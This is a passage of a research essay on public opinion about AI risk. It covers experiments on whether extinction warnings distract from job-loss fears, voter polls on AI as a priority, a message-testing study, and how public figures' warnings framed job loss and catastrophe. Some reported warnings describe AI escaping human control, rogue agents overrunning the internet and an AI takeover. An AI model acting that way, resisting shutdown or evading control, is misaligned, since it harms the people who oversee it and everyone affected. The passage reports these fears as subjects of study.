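Study 1 found some spillover from one fear to the other. Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, almost two-thirds as much as it raised their ratings for existential harm. In Study 3, ratings for immediate harm rose about half as much as those for existential harm, and that smaller rise could be due to chance. A general unease about AI would produce this pattern, because a frightening headline would increase the unease and so raise every rating. Reasoning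 would also produce it, because someone who reads that AI may become powerful enough to overthrow humanity has some reason to think it could also do an accountant's job.

The exception is the 0.42-point fall in the rated impact of immediate harms in Study 2. It narrowly misses the usual significance threshold after the adjustment, but would have passed easily without it. People in that study didn't come to see immediate harms as less likely, but losing a job may have seemed less significant compared with the end of humanity, which they had just read about. That would be a problem for campaigners on present harms, because their audience would still expect layoffs but care less about them.

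In Study 3, however, the rated impact rose slightly. Working back from the published P value, the true effect in that study was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. The two studies' results differ by 0.53 points, more than chance would usually produce, so differences between the studies may be part of the reason. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. Participants in Study 2 also rated only one randomly chosen outcome of each type, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Hoes and Gilardi describe the evidence on impact as mixed and conclude that there was no consistent sign of distraction. That seems fair, though a small comparison effect is still possible.

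Whichever headlines people read, they rated immediate harms as more likely within ten years than existential ones, and about equal in impact. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* says that "we fear for our jobs more than we fear for our survival". The ratings don't quite show this, because they cover immediate harms as a group, and people can be more frightened of the less likely of two dangers.

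### What five headlines can't show

None of the three main questions measured how worried people were. A participant could believe as firmly as before that AI will destroy jobs but think about it half as often, much as Britons kept believing in climate change while tweeting about it less. The experiments are therefore good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss immediate harms, but they are weak evidence about worry and don't measure attention. The researchers also invited some people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to political action, but the article reports results only for capability, likelihood and impact.

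The experiments also didn't make the stories compete for readers' attention. Suppose people rate the impact of job loss at 7.0 on average after reading nothing, 7.5 after reading about layoffs, and 7.0 after reading about extinction. Comparing the extinction group with the control group would show no distraction. But if a newspaper dropped its story on layoffs to make room for one on extinction, its readers' average rating would be 7.0 instead of 7.5. Measuring this loss requires comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate harms, and the article's text doesn't report that comparison.

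The effect on job loss is hard to see in the results because it is only one of the immediate harms averaged together. Suppose there are four such harms with equal weight, and reading about extinction lowers the rated impact of job loss by 0.8 points but doesn't change the others. The average would fall by only 0.2 points, which Study 3 doesn't rule out. The rating for job loss could also have risen while another fell. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so other researchers can check any outcome that participants rated separately.

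The article also does not report the reverse effect, whether headlines about immediate harms changed people's views of extinction. The effect may not be the same in both directions. A story about extinction implies that AI will become extremely capable, which makes job loss more believable, whereas a story about a biased hiring program implies that AI is unreliable, which could make a takeover seem either more likely or more absurd.

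Participants read the headlines only once, in early or mid-2024. Repeated warnings could have a larger effect, or people could get used to them. Opposite reactions may also have cancelled out in the averages.

### Telling people that AI will take their jobs

Another experiment, by Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University, started with job loss and tested whether people worry more about automation when experts expect it sooner. They randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups, according to UC Merced's summary, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The control group read no forecast.

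The texts described experts who predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace people in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, rated how much they worried about job loss, and gave their views on policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation. Menon and Zhang were testing construal level theory, which deals with how people judge a risk depending on how far away in time it seems. If a risk is more alarming when it seems closer, the 2026 forecast should have worried people the most.

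Forecasts with earlier dates produced no more worry than those with later ones. When the researchers combined the three groups that had read a forecast, these people were more worried about technological unemployment than people who hadn't read one, but they were no more in favour of any of the policies. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly when the researchers looked at each group separately. The researchers suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible.

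That detail may mean very little. Each group had about 610 people, so if worry were a yes-or-no answer that split people evenly, a difference of less than about six percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The 2060 group may have ended up just above the threshold and the others just below it. The same press release says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which contradicts the study's abstract.

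The texts in the experiment stated that more capable AI would replace workers, so readers didn't have to work out the effect on employment themselves. Even so, worry rose only modestly. A warning that AI might escape human control, with no mention of work, would probably raise economic fear even less, unless it was much more vivid or came from someone people trusted more. This expectation fits the small and inconsistent rise in ratings of immediate harm that Hoes and Gilardi found.

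The effect may have been modest partly because people already expected job losses. That can't be the whole explanation, because in polls from the same period only about a third of workers were concerned about their own jobs, hours or pay. Many people may not have believed the forecast. Menon and Zhang surveyed them in March 2024. By late 2025, the average American worker put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%, according to *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026). The same text might have a larger effect on people who have since watched AI do some of their own work.

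The distraction hypothesis also assumes that when people worry less about jobs, politicians come under less pressure to protect workers. In this experiment, people who worried slightly more about jobs didn't want more protection for workers. So a small drop in worry after a warning about extinction might not reduce support for protection either. Larger or longer-lasting changes in worry could still affect that support.

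The experiment doesn't show whether fear of job loss feeds fear of catastrophe, because all its reported outcomes concern work and economic policy. More recent experiments have also focused on economics. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to study why AI hasn't become a strongly polarising issue. They examined what people know about automation and how they expect it to affect the economy. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI* corrects people's beliefs about how easily AI could automate their own job, then measures their economic anxiety and support for policies.

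No published experiment seems to have tested whether telling people that AI threatens their jobs makes them more afraid of losing control of AI. This is a serious gap because an effect in this direction matters most to anyone who hopes to turn worry about layoffs into support for rules against catastrophe.

### Newspapers, governments and donors

The critics' concerns went beyond individual opinion. Nature's editors were concerned about who dominates the debate, and Hanna and Bender about what regulators look at. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis for individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make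 well-documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

Limits on attention are easier to see in institutions than in people, because a summit's agenda has a fixed number of hours. The British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues regard this as natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming rather than local air pollution.

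Most of their other examples suggest that concern about AI catastrophe has not distracted from current harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered job displacement along with bias, fraud and disinformation. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew after extinction became a prominent subject, and AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding.

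This is useful evidence, but it can't show what would have happened without the warnings. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 60 of them about present harms. Interest in AI then surges, and they publish 300, of which 120 are about present harms. Coverage of present harms has doubled, but its share has fallen from 60% to 40%. Had it kept its share, there would have been 180 articles. A critic could blame the extinction warnings for the missing 60, while a defender could reply that fear of extinction made editors interested in AI in the first place. Counting articles doesn't settle which of them is right, and a count that combines all present harms wouldn't show what had happened to coverage of job loss.

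*From Paperclips to Bombs* analysed posts on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in existential risk from AI, and found that discussion turned toward more tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT. GPT-4 had a similar but smaller effect. The forum didn't split into rival camps, and most users kept writing about the whole range of risks. They are far more interested in AI than the average newspaper reader, but if fear of extinction crowded out other concerns, it would probably do so among them.

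## Why people who expect disaster rarely make AI a priority

Fear of extinction from AI doesn't seem to displace people's other worries about AI, but it doesn't seem to make AI a higher political priority for them either. In Jain's survey, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, and nearly all of them, 25% of all voters, left AI out of their top two issues. Among all voters, 6% put AI in their top two.

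### Two voters in 27

Those three percentages mean that, of every 100 voters, 27 expect extinction and 25 of those 27 don't rank AI highly, which leaves two who do. Six voters in all rank AI highly, so the other four must be among the 73 who didn't call extinction likely.

| Out of 100 voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
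| Everyone else | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

About 7.4% of voters who expect extinction rank AI highly (2 ÷ 27), compared with 5.5% of other voters (4 ÷ 73). If the belief and the priority were unrelated, 1.6 voters in 100 would have both (27% of 6), and about two do. The correlation is roughly 0.04, close to zero.

The estimate that 2% of voters both expect extinction and rank AI highly is uncertain because it is the difference between two rounded figures. The 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the 25% anything from 24.5% to 25.5%, so the overlap could be as small as 1% or as large as 3%. If it is 1%, voters who expect extinction are about half as likely as others to rank AI highly (3.8% against 7.5%), but if it is 3%, they are about three times as likely (10.9% against 3.4%). Even with exact figures, a gap of two percentage points between the groups could be due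 to chance, because only about 810 people in the survey expected extinction.

The poll therefore can't prove that the belief makes no difference. But however the figures were rounded, about nine in ten voters who expect extinction left AI out of their top two issues, partly because few voters of any kind rank AI highly. Even if all six voters who chose AI had expected extinction, 21 of the 27 believers would still have chosen other issues. The two believers who did choose AI may also have been thinking about layoffs or data centres.

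### Where AI ranks among other issues

Other pollsters found that AI ranked just as low among voters' priorities in the spring and summer of 2026. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,012 likely voters picked the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. AI was the biggest issue for 1% and the second biggest for 3%, while 46% gave one of their two choices to the cost of living. Yet 43% of these voters thought AI would be more harmful than helpful for humanity, and 36% thought the opposite. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), 1% of 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts wanted Congress to make AI its top priority.

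AI ranks no higher when people answer without a list. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked people in June to name the most important political issue in a few words. The results listed climate separately, at 1%, but not AI. Anyone who wrote only "AI" is presumably among the 6% listed as "other", though the pollster may have counted an answer like "AI taking our jobs" under the economy, which came first with 34%.

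In April, only 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterm elections, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living.

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a set of polls and experiments from a firm that tests messages for Democrats, ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues in importance in early 2026. AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue, although an issue that starts near the bottom has the most room to climb.

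After the September warnings, an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults on October 8–12 found that 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, far behind the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%), according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The 35% is hard to compare with the earlier 6% because AP-NORC's respondents could choose many issues, and on average chose more than three of these five, whereas Jain's voters could choose only two in total.

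Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reported a similar order in Gallup's October survey, with the economy, health care and the Iran war first. Gallup also found that 30% of registered voters considered data centre construction extremely important to their vote, but people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills without fearing layoffs or extinction. On election day, PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reported that about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, which left about 3 in 10 for everything else, including AI. None of these autumn polls repeated a question from the spring, so they can't show whether the warnings made AI a higher priority.

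People can see AI as a threat without making it a priority. 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from early October in which 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. Fewer said the same about foreign competition (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). The poll also found that 62% worried that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future. Yet in Echelon's ranking, immigration had 14% and AI had 4%.

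Some of the 23% of Echelon's respondents who chose "jobs and the economy" may have had AI in mind, so rankings probably understate economic fears about AI. They are less likely to understate fears of catastrophe, because few options on the list besides AI would fit a voter's worry that AI will end humanity.

### A contest between 18 messages

In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations tested which warnings about AI are most persuasive to Americans. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages of about the same length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They recruited 1,063 people from online panels and weighted the answers by sex, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

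The method, called MaxDiff (short for maximum difference scaling), works like this:

1. A respondent sees four of the 18 messages, chosen at random.
2. She picks the most compelling and the least compelling of the four.
3. She does this 15 times with different sets, so she sees each message three or four times on average.
4. The researchers score each message according to how often people picked it as most or least compelling. In the simplest version, a message that was the favourite in 40% of its appearances and the least favourite in 15% scores +25.
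5. They average the scores of the three messages on each theme.

Choosing the best and worst of four messages takes little effort, and from it researchers learn which message a person ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs. Only the order of the middle two remains unknown. The format also prevents people from calling everything very worrying, which is a problem with ordinary ratings of AI dangers.

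Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children. The three messages about children did about equally well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

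The scores only compare the 18 messages with each other, so a message with a low score may still be persuasive. Someone who would rate the jobs messages nine out of ten and the extinction messages eight might choose extinction as the least compelling every time. Since everyone saw the same kinds of messages, the test also can't show whether reading about extinction makes people more willing to act than reading nothing.

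Three messages are also a small sample of the possible arguments about extinction, and one message can shift a theme's average. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero. Keeping the messages equally short may have favoured those about job loss, because everyone knows what a layoff is, but a sentence or two leaves little room to explain how software could kill everyone.

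The messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Since these weapons could also cause a catastrophe, the test is evidence that extinction is a weak theme, not that people ignore every warning about mass death.

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they measured only which ones people called compelling. They also work for organisations that campaign on AI risk, and they wrote all the messages themselves. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the result, since campaigners who fear extinction might have hoped that messages about extinction would be rated most compelling. But the result supports their recommended strategy of beginning with everyday harms.

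Blue Rose Research came closer to measuring a political effect. It combined experiments on more than 1,000 short videos and compared how much each one increased support for Democrats. Videos attacking AI companies and promising to protect workers did better than videos on other topics. However, the sample script it published also promises a guaranteed job, free health care and protection of incomes up to $250,000. Voters may like those promises whether or not they fear AI, and supporting a Democrat doesn't necessarily mean they have made AI a priority.

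### Death, doubling and distance

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction don't lead to action. They took all three from research on other subjects and acknowledge that nobody has directly tested them on AI.

According to terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by dismissing the reminder or by clinging more tightly to what they already believe. People would therefore pay brief attention to a message that AI will kill everyone, then reject it.

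A strong psychological defence against the idea of extinction would explain why most voters don't call it likely, but it fits badly with the quarter who do and still rank other issues higher. They haven't rejected the message, but they may avoid dwelling on it, which would look the same as not caring in a poll. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause it, which is also hard to reconcile with a strong defence.

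Participants in the focus groups repeatedly brought up the suicides of two teenagers who had become attached to chatbots, so people don't avoid every story about AI and death. This may be because another person's death is easier to think about than one's own. But Trippenbach and colleagues also accept that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed public opinion, which they attribute to living memories of bombed cities. If they are right, reminders of mass death can move people who can picture the danger, so the difficulty with AI comes more from trouble picturing the danger than from the thought of death.

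People tend to underestimate exponential growth because they expect a quantity to grow by the same amount each year even when it grows by the same percentage. Suppose some measure of AI's ability doubles every year. After ten years it will be 1,024 times as high. Someone who sees it double in the first year and expects it to keep rising by the same amount will predict that it will be only 11 times as high. That person could believe that AI will eventually become dangerous and still think there is plenty of time.

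Some of the evidence fits the idea that people give AI low priority because the danger seems distant. The students interviewed in Budapest placed the worst futures a century or two away, and Americans told YouGov they expected AI to compare only slightly better with professionals in ten years than it did in 2026. But in the AP-NORC poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders, 64% said AI was developing too fast. Making the danger seem closer may also do little to increase concern. Menon and Zhang's forecasts of job losses in 2026 worried people no more than their forecasts for 2060, though a forecast of extinction might have a different effect.

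People who expect an AI disaster may not make it a priority because they lack a personal connection to it. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Most people have lost a job or know someone who has, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. As evidence, Trippenbach and colleagues cite Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the British AI summit, then rose in August 2025 amid news about a teenager's suicide. This is suggestive, but searches mostly follow the news and don't show what people will vote for.

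Jain similarly argues that the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion can then change very quickly. He compares this to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States, would be unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. In the same survey, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but they did not oppose bans in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has already had the most effect.

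This is the most convincing of the three explanations, but whether a danger is easy to picture and already happening to someone seems to matter more than whether it is personal. People over 65 with grown-up children responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, though most of them have presumably retired. Non-parents ranked children second. Many voters who care about the Iran war or the state of democracy have no direct experience of either. Voters can't respond to extinction after it happens, but they could respond to a smaller AI disaster.

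### Doubt, powerlessness and more urgent bills

Another possibility is that many people don't really believe what they tell pollsters. A respondent who has never thought about extinction may call it likely because the question makes it sound serious, then forget about it. Blue Rose Research found a clear sign that a question can create concern in this way. In March 2026, 56% of Americans were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned that this would happen for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high as the first because it includes job losses from AI, so mentioning AI evidently made the danger feel more real.

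If many of the 27% were insincere, the belief might affect priorities more than the overlap suggests. Suppose that, of every 100 voters, only seven of the 27 who stated the belief meant it, and the other 20 ranked AI highly at the same rate as everyone else, 5.5%. Those 20 would account for 1.1 of the two voters in the overlap, leaving 0.9 among the seven sincere believers, or about 13%. The most favourable rounding would raise that share to about a third. Even then, most of the sincere believers would have put other issues first.

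People may also believe in the danger but see no way to vote against it. In July 2026, 51% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by 商傳媒, 57% of voters thought the Trump administration wasn't taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress. Even an issue that matters to voters does little to help them choose between candidates when neither party seems to offer a solution.

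Most Americans don't necessarily consider the danger unstoppable. EconoTimes cites Quinnipiac's September finding that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI even if they slowed its development, and people rarely support rules they think are pointless. They may doubt the politicians rather than the rules. None of these polls asked the people who expect extinction whether anything could prevent it, so the polls can't test this explanation.

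Finally, voters may have more urgent problems. In Echelon's survey, 36% could only just pay for basic necessities and another 19% struggled to. Someone who is behind on the rent could reasonably pick the cost of living and corruption as her two choices, even if she is frightened of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario and is very worried about AI, said in October that it wasn't most Americans' top concern and shouldn't be.

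Voters also rarely prioritize other possible causes of extinction. When YouGov asked Americans what was most likely to end humanity, they picked nuclear war and climate change far more often than AI. But in Echelon Insights' ranking, only 6% chose the environment and climate change as one of their two main issues, and 8% chose national security, the closest option to nuclear war. This is evidence against explanations that apply only to AI, such as its unusually fast growth. When asked for their main issues, people seem to name problems they want the government to fix now, and these rarely include extinction from any cause.

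### Job loss as a private problem

Economic fear did best in the message test, but its political force is limited too, because people in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups often saw job loss as their own problem to solve. This can be sensible for one worker. Marlene, the bookkeeper, can sign up for a course this week and get the whole benefit if it works. A law to protect bookkeepers would need thousands of people to campaign for it, and she would be covered whether or not she joined them. But retraining works less well when everyone does it, because the displaced bookkeepers may all apply for the same few jobs.

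Few people reject government help in principle. Only 15% told Blue Rose Research that the government shouldn't intervene to protect people from AI job losses, while 54% wanted it to prioritise creating well-paid jobs and 17% wanted direct income support. Asked to choose, 58% preferred helping displaced workers even if it limited tech companies' profits, and 20% preferred incentives for those companies to keep innovating. Most (79%) were concerned that the government had no plan. But people can want a plan without acting to get one. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, making people more worried about job loss didn't increase their support for protecting workers.

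Trippenbach and colleagues did find one group, which they call Tech-Positive Urbanites, whose members were politically active and very worried about their own jobs. They mostly had mid-level white-collar jobs, were keen users of AI and went to protests much more often than average. In focus groups, they described AI as part of a wider loss of control, and some blamed rich people in the technology industry who, they said, cared only about money. The researchers chose this group partly because its members were politically active, so the finding doesn't show that fear for one's job leads to activism.

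Voters who fear extinction from AI usually put other issues first. Workers who fear losing their jobs may treat the threat as a private problem and stay out of politics because they can retrain or save money instead. This can't explain why voters give extinction a low priority, because neither retraining nor saving would protect them from it.

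## What warnings by famous people do to the two fears

Hardly anyone can check whether a very capable AI system would let people shut it down, so most people have to decide whom to believe. Since 2014 they have heard warnings from physicists, billionaires, AI researchers and a prince. Many have warned of both job loss and catastrophe, but usually as separate items in a list. There is little evidence that the warnings change what the public fears, and nearly all of it concerns catastrophe rather than jobs.

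### Why it matters who is speaking

A source cue is information about who is speaking, which people use as a shortcut in judging a message. In 1951, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles under different names. One article, about whether atomic submarines were feasible, named either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* as its source. The articles changed more minds when students trusted the source. Four weeks later this difference had disappeared, apparently because many students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

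Listeners look for signs that a speaker knows the subject, is honest and has nothing to gain. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, does well on all three. He left Google in 2023 so he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. Stephen Hawking was a cosmologist, but many listeners knew him as one of the cleverest people alive and may not have cared that he had no special knowledge of AI.

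Company heads see new AI systems before the public does, but they also sell them. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much" and 3% had a lot. Many people don't know the individual executives well enough to judge them. In a poll of about 1,800 people that Tech Oversight (2026) posted in January, 44% had no opinion of Sam Altman, even though the question identified him as OpenAI's chief executive, compared with 18% for Mark Zuckerberg. When Altman issues a warning, many listeners probably think of him as the head of an AI company rather than as a person they like or dislike.

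Entertainers, royals and most politicians know little more about AI than their audiences do. They can bring the subject to people who never read technology news, and they also signal which political side supports a cause. For example, the Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, both signed a statement about AI in 2025, and a conservative who would ignore her might listen to him.

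A speaker can also be an expert on one danger but not the other. Hinton's knowledge of neural networks is much more useful for judging whether developers can control them than for predicting how many accountants firms will employ, which also depends on prices, laws and demand. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and he later conceded that he had been wrong about the timing and had spoken too broadly. A Nobel laureate in physics is more likely to make the news than a labour economist, but the economist may be a better guide to the future of jobs.

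### Which danger each warning named

Hawking warned of both dangers. In December 2014 he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it could redesign itself faster than humans could evolve. In 2016 he wrote in the Guardian that AI would probably extend job losses "deep into the middle classes". He expected this to widen inequality and divide societies just when humanity needed to cooperate on threats such as climate change and epidemics. Anjali, the nurse who pictures layoffs leading to riots and then to catastrophe, tells a similar story, but the threats Hawking listed there did not include a machine takeover.

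Elon Musk's best-known early warning was only about catastrophe. "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014. In 2017 he warned US state governors about jobs too, predicting that "robots will be able to do everything better than us", and called AI a risk to the existence of civilisation. Both warnings to the governors depend on machines becoming more capable than people, but he didn't argue that unemployment would contribute to a catastrophe.

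In March 2023 Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many AI researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. They asked whether people should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". In the next two sentences, they asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and then asked about losing control of civilisation. These were separate questions, and the letter didn't describe how one outcome would lead to another. But someone like Curtis, the warehouse worker who sees robots on his shift and robots in films as parts of the same takeover, could easily read them as one event.

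The extinction statement of May 2023 was much narrower. Its single 22-word sentence mentioned pandemics and nuclear war but not work. Its signatories included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). The statement did not explain how AI might cause extinction, so readers had to supply their own explanation.

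Hinton has probably done more than any other scientist to publicise both fears, and he gives them different causes. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%, because people have little experience of controlling anything more intelligent than themselves. In 2025 he predicted that rich people would cause mass unemployment by using AI to replace workers. "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system," he told the Financial Times. On this view, millions could lose their jobs even if people had perfect control of AI, and making the economy fairer would do little to prevent a takeover.

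Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most famous forecast that was only about jobs. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He imagined a future in which cancer is cured and the economy grows 10% a year, but a fifth of people have no work. In this forecast, AI works extremely well and people keep control of it.

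The statement on superintelligence of October 2025 came closer to joining the fears. The Future of Life Institute organised it, and the signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan, Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the musician will.i.am, as well as Hinton and Bengio. The introduction described concerns "ranging from human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" through lost freedoms to "even potential human extinction". This wording puts obsolescence and extinction at the mild and severe ends of one scale, but doesn't claim that one leads to the other. The sentence that people signed mentioned neither danger and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. In his own comment, Prince Harry said that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it", which could cover both fears.

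Warnings became much more frequent in September 2026. By 6 September, Sloan (2026) had described growing agreement in the industry that research should slow down in *Pacing consensus*. He quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. A few days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives".

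On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for companies to increase AI's capabilities more slowly. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed in social media posts, according to the New York Times report *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). This was a change for Amodei, who in January had dismissed even a substantial slowdown as untenable.

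Amodei's essay lists three serious risks near the beginning: losing control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and "serious economic disruption". He adds that a race between companies for commercial advantage can make all three worse. He therefore gives job loss and catastrophe a shared cause, but doesn't say that one leads to the other.

Far more people see the news about Amodei's 3,800-word essay than read it. Axios's very short first report, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), led with his fear that rogue AI agents might overrun the internet, perhaps within six months, and didn't mention jobs. Anyone who saw only this report would have learned about just one of the several dangers the essay named.

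The most recent warnings have also focused on losing control of AI. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

| Warning | On work | On catastrophe |
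|---|---|---|
| Hawking, 2014 and 2016 | Job losses "deep into the middle classes" | "the end of the human race" |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | "automate away all the jobs" | Nonhuman minds that "replace us" |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nothing | Extinction |
| Amodei's forecast, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone | Nothing |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | "human economic obsolescence" | "potential human extinction" |
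| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | "serious economic disruption" | Losing control of AI systems |

Of these warnings, only Hawking's article describes a chain from unemployment to disaster. If many people believe in such a chain, they probably didn't get the idea from the warnings. People who followed the warnings closely would more likely see job loss and runaway AI as two unrelated problems, as Marlene, the bookkeeper, does.

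### What happened after the 2023 warnings

The pause letter and the extinction statement received enormous publicity but seem to have aroused little curiosity. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through both events and the British AI summit that November. They also say that about 60% of people in various polls have been worried about losing control of AI, and that there is no strong evidence that share has grown.

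Search data are a crude measure of fear. Google reports searches relative to the highest point on the chart, so a term can look flat because another term on the same chart had a huge spike. Suppose searches for one phrase triple from 1,000 to 3,000 a day, while another phrase on the chart peaks at 300,000. The first line would rise from about 0.3 to 1 on a scale of 100, which is hard to see. People who have just read an article about extinction may also feel no need to search for it.

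In July 2023, less than two months after the extinction statement, YouGov asked 1,001 US voters whether they agreed with its exact wording. Kestin and Soares report that 70% did. In 2024, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence. The students may have thought harder about it, or they may have been more sceptical from the start. There were no matching surveys from before the statement, so these results can't show whether the famous signatures persuaded anyone.

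YouGov's question about the end of the human race is slightly more informative, because concern fell by about ten points between 2023 and late 2024. The warnings may have caused a scare that faded as they left the news, or people may have gotten used to ChatGPT, which many first tried in 2023. Either way, the warnings of 2023 didn't produce a lasting rise on this measure.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that during the alarm of 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often on social media. He thought they put people off with language that resembled religion or science fiction, and that a backlash was inevitable. This is a theory about source cues, since it implies that the same concerns would have been better received from calmer spokespeople. Amodei offers it as his impression, and he is not a neutral judge because he competes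 with these people for public attention.

### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares measured opinion immediately before and after a warning. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is well known in AI safety but not widely known to the public. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, including that systems trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

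About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming nobody outside the companies did much to stop them. They picked one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints.

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people, 54 out of 89, didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. People who had previously heard little about the subject changed the most:

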